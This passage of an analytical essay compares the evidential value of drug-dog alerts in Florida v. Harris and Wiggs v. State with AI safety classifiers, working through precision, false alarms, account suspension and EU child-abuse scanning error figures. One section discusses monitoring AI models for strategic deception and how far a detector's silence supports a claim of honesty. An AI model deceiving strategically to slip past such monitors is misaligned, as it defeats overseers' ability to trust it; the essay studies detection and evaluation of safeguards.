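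The two sides were closer than the result suggests. The NACDL and ACLU, which supported Harris, also opposed a rigid checklist, and Harris's lawyer declined to defend one at the hearing. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much a certificate proves by itself.

### The Court's reasons and the replies to them

Kagan first objects that field records omit misses. They do, but this has little bearing on whether an alert justifies a search, which depends on how often alerts are correct. Police can calculate that without knowing how many cars the dog missed.

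She also argues that an alert may be right even if the search finds nothing, because the drugs may be well hidden or may be gone but have left a residual odour. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* calls such alerts "unconfirmed" rather than false. NACDL and ACLU reply that probable cause concerns what police will find now, not what was once in the car. A valet or a stranger could have left the smell on a door handle. They add that the residual odour explanation is usually a guess, since police rarely have evidence of what caused the alert.

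I think the reply is right about how to count these alerts. A dog that smells old traces of drugs may be doing what its trainers taught it, but its alerts are still a poor guide to finding drugs. Kagan answers that a drug smell usually makes it likely enough that police will find drugs or other evidence of a crime to justify a search. Field records could help show how likely that is.

Silberman (2011), in *Wiggs v. State*, applied Florida's rule, which the US Supreme Court later overturned, to a dog named Zuul. Zuul was certified and had never alerted to an empty vehicle or room in training. On the road, he alerted to 14 of 17 vehicles, and deputies found drugs in four of the 14. The state claimed that his accuracy was 100%, because his handler had noted some connection with drugs in each of the other cases. The judges accepted this explanation in only one case, in which the handler himself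 had smelled burnt marijuana. That raised Zuul's accuracy from 29% to 36%, which they still considered too low.

Because the sample is only 14 alerts, the Wilson interval for Zuul's four finds is wide, from 12% to 55%, and his true rate could have been above or below what most judges would accept. But nothing in his training record indicated that most of his alerts would turn up nothing.

Kagan considers controlled tests a better measure because the testers know where the drugs are. NACDL and ACLU object that the handler often knows too, as Wheetley did when he hid the drugs for Aldo's weekly exercises. They also point out that standards vary, since one American association certified drug dogs that were 70% accurate, while the US Customs Service required 100%. Phipps (2014), in *Probable Cause on a Leash*, warns that courts will accept almost any certificate unless they define what counts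 as a genuine certifying organisation.

Conditions outside the test can also change a dog's error rate. In one experiment that NACDL and ACLU cite, stronger background odours raised a dog's false-alert rate from less than 10% to almost 60%.

Even a blind, realistic test can't establish a dog's precision in traffic, and judges disagree about how high it needs to be. The Supreme Court has refused to express probable cause as a percentage, but Phipps cites a survey in which 166 federal judges gave figures from 10% to 90%, with an average of about 45%. A dog with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate reaches 45% precision if about 8% of the cars it sniffs contain drugs. That share would have to be about 1% to satisfy the least demanding judges and 50% to satisfy the most demanding one.

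Other evidence can make up part of the difference. A driver's behaviour may give police reason to think a particular car is more likely than average to contain drugs, and Kagan's approach lets judges take this into account.

Justice Kagan's last argument in *Florida v. Harris* is that police have their own incentive to want accurate dogs, since false alerts waste time and expose officers to needless risk. NACDL and ACLU respond that tight budgets may push police towards cheaper and less rigorous training. The ruling also weakened the incentive to keep field records. The Ohio Attorney General's *Florida v Harris U S Supreme Court Feb 19 2013* tells officers that not keeping a field log won't affect their ability to obtain probable cause. Defendants can still ask about a dog's field performance, but this helps them little if the police never recorded it.

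### What the ruling does and doesn't decide

The ruling concerns probable cause for a search, which requires much less certainty than proof of guilt. The case against Harris rested on the ingredients in his truck and his admission that he regularly made methamphetamine, not on Aldo's alert. In *Wiggs*, Judge Altenbernd contrasted drug dogs, which only give an officer roadside information about whether to search, with breathalysers, whose results are often the critical evidence of drunk driving at trial.

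The ruling also doesn't make every certified dog's alert sufficient for probable cause. NC Criminal Law's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* (2013) includes the qualification "normally" in its title. A judge could still reject an alert if, for example, the officer cued the dog or the team was working in unfamiliar conditions.

### Which reasons apply to software

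Kagan's argument for controlled tests is weaker for software. Police usually don't search a car when the dog doesn't alert, so the dog's misses go unrecorded. A developer who stores conversations can sample the ones a classifier didn't flag and check them for misses.

A review that finds nothing is also easier to interpret than a drug search that finds nothing. An officer may have missed hidden drugs, but a reviewer can read the same words that triggered the classifier. If the conversation turns out to be nuclear coursework, the alert was false, even if the conversation contained many of the classifier's indicators. Doubt remains when the target category depends on intent, as weapons development and deception do.

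Whether testers know the right answer also depends on the category. They know it when they hid cocaine in a car themselves, but not when they instructed a model to lie.

Kagan's best argument against a fixed list still applies to classifiers. She asks how a rookie dog, which has no field record, could satisfy Florida's test, and a new classifier has no field record either. But its developer can run it on live traffic for a few weeks and have people check its alerts before they affect any users.

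AI companies have less incentive to avoid false alerts than the police do in Kagan's account. A false alert leads the police to waste time on a search, but a wrongly blocked reply does an AI company little harm unless many users complain or leave. For software, I would therefore trust a random sample of reviewed alerts over a laboratory test to measure precision. Controlled tests are still needed to estimate the detection rate, especially when real examples of the harm are too rare to sample.

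### How much evidence different uses need

Altenbernd doubted that a dog's 36% success rate should rule out a drug search, and said he would certainly hope it was enough to justify a search for explosives at an airport. The dog would be no more accurate there, but ignoring a correct alert could be disastrous.

A simple formula captures this. Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct alert and C the cost of acting on a false one. If p is the precision, acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

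p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of finding a harmful conversation is 99 times the burden of reviewing a harmless one, a precision above 1% is enough to justify review. Suspending accounts requires a precision above 90% if suspending an innocent user is nine times as bad as leaving a harmful account open.

The comparison below is the author's own synthesis, not a published standard.

| Use of the alert | Error rate that matters most | Least evidence that would support it |
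|---|---|---|
| Send a case to a reviewer | Share of harmful cases missed | A test on realistic harmful cases, and a live trial that shows reviewers can handle the alerts |
| Block a reply | False positive rate in each group of harmless users | Tests on likely neighbouring sources, and a reviewed sample of blocked replies |
| Suspend an account | Share of suspended users who are innocent | Human review of each case, and an independent check of a random sample |
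| Report a person to the authorities | Share of reported people who are innocent | Human review, and evidence of harm beyond the detector's indicators |
| Claim that an AI system is honest | Share of the relevant deception missed | Tests on verified examples of that deception in the same model |

Sending a case to a reviewer is most like the search in *Harris*, because the alert only leads someone to look. At 5% precision, reviewers read 19 harmless conversations for every harmful one they find. That may be acceptable, although it means strangers read conversations that the people who wrote them may have thought were private. The detection rate matters most, because reviewers never see the conversations the detector misses.

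A classifier that blocks replies does so before anyone checks whether it is right. One wrongly blocked reply may be a small nuisance, because the user can rephrase the question, but being blocked every day is a serious problem for someone whose legitimate work resembles the harm. An overall false positive rate doesn't show whether mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people, so it is not enough to justify automatic blocking.

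False alarms also accumulate when a company judges accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and a user has 1,000 of them in a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

Requiring three alerts before a suspension would cut this to about 1.4% if the errors were independent, but they are unlikely to be. A student whose coursework triggers the classifier one time in ten can expect three alerts from 30 questions. A person should therefore read the conversations before suspending the account, and someone else should check a random sample of the decisions. If that check finds no errors in 300 suspensions, the rule of three supports a claim that no more than about 1% of suspended users are innocent.

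Reporting someone to the police can do harm that an apology and a restored account won't repair. A reviewer who works from the same list of indicators as the classifier might only confirm that the indicators are there. A police report should rest on more than those indicators, such as an illegal image that the reviewer has seen or an explicit plan to hurt someone. Even a low error rate may be too high for a large service, since 1,000 innocent people would be reported if 1% of 100,000 reports were wrong.

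To support a claim that an AI system is honest, a developer would rely on the absence of alerts, so misses matter most. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model deceives in a certain way. A detector with a 1% false positive rate monitors the model in a test and raises no alert. If the detector would have caught the deception 95% of the time, the chance that the model deceives falls to about 0.6%. At a 40% detection rate, it falls only to about 6%.

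We can't tell from a detection rate measured on instructed lies which calculation applies to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues found that verified examples of strategic deception are lacking. Without them, a developer can't use the absence of alerts from a probe to support a general claim that a model is honest. The developer may be able to support a narrower claim, such as that the model rarely contradicts its own usual answers to factual questions.

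### What official guidance asks of AI developers

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, recommends five steps for testing safeguards against misuse. Developers should:

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming
2. describe the safeguards they plan to use
3. collect evidence that these work, for example from red-teaming and tests on existing datasets
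4. plan regular reassessments, because attackers may find new jailbreaks
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The Institute also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It suggests that developers share their final justification with relevant third parties and publish a version, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

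The first step would have helped with many of the detectors described above, because a company that has to write "this classifier must detect attempts to develop a nuclear weapon" can more easily see that a test on listed indicators measures something else. But the Institute's summary sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention false alarms on harmless users, so a classifier that blocked half of all chemistry students could meet its stated requirement. The fifth step also lets the developer decide what is sufficient.

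The Institute followed this with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which gives an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This format suits detectors trained on proxies because it can expose a missing step in the argument. "The classifier caught 95% of our test prompts" supports "the classifier will catch 95% of real attempts" only if the test prompts resemble real attempts. In a safety case, the developer would have to state that assumption and give evidence for it. The assumption could still be false, so outside reviewers should check it first.

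### What European providers report about their errors

European law goes further in one respect by calling for companies to report error figures from real use. A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules lets messaging and email services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the EU restored it in July, to run until 3 April 2028. The new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*.

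The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives these error figures for 2023 and 2024:

| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What the provider counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items that Meta acted on and later restored |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
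| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Appeals that led LinkedIn to reverse its decision |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data to calculate a rate |

All of these figures give the share of alerts or actions that were wrong, not the false positive rate. The companies calculated them too differently for the figures to be ranked. LinkedIn's 0% reflects zero reversals out of zero appeals, so it is not evidence of accuracy.

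Meta's reported error rate of 0.32% treats every decision that users didn't appeal as correct, much as SoundThinking does with gunshot alerts that nobody disputes. In 2023 Meta acted on 3.6 million items, and users appealed about 254,500 of these decisions. Meta restored about 11,600 items, so by its own judgement 4.6% of the appealed decisions were wrong. The overall error rate is probably lower than that, because people wrongly accused have more reason to appeal, but some innocent users may have given up without appealing.

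Google's and Yubo's figures are more useful because people checked what the software had flagged. The gap between them is unsurprising. Google's figure covers hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Yubo, a social app, was looking for new images and grooming, where software has to infer the harm from patterns. A match with a known image is much closer to direct evidence than a conversation that resembles grooming, so a company should require more review before acting on such a conversation.

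When a system scans billions of items, even a tiny error rate produces many false alerts. Microsoft scanned more than 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material. A false positive rate of one in a million would have added about 11,700 false alerts. More than 800 scientists and researchers argued in an open letter that current systems can't work reliably for hundreds of millions of users, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026).

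The Commission adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the companies said it came too late for these figures. They also combined the errors of all their technologies instead of reporting them separately. The published error figures cover only false positives, so they don't show how much abuse material the systems missed.

*Chat control evaluation report*, by Breyer, a critic of the scanning, quotes the Commission as saying that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. Better figures on what happens after a report would help. Most EU countries receive their reports through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, and few of these countries state how many reports led to an investigation. Denmark, an exception, received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, about one for every five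 reports. That 19% isn't the precision of the reports, because one case can cover several of them. Sweden's authorities say that this happens there, and that some reports describe nothing illegal under Swedish law. To separate these explanations, the police would have to record why each report did not lead to a new case.
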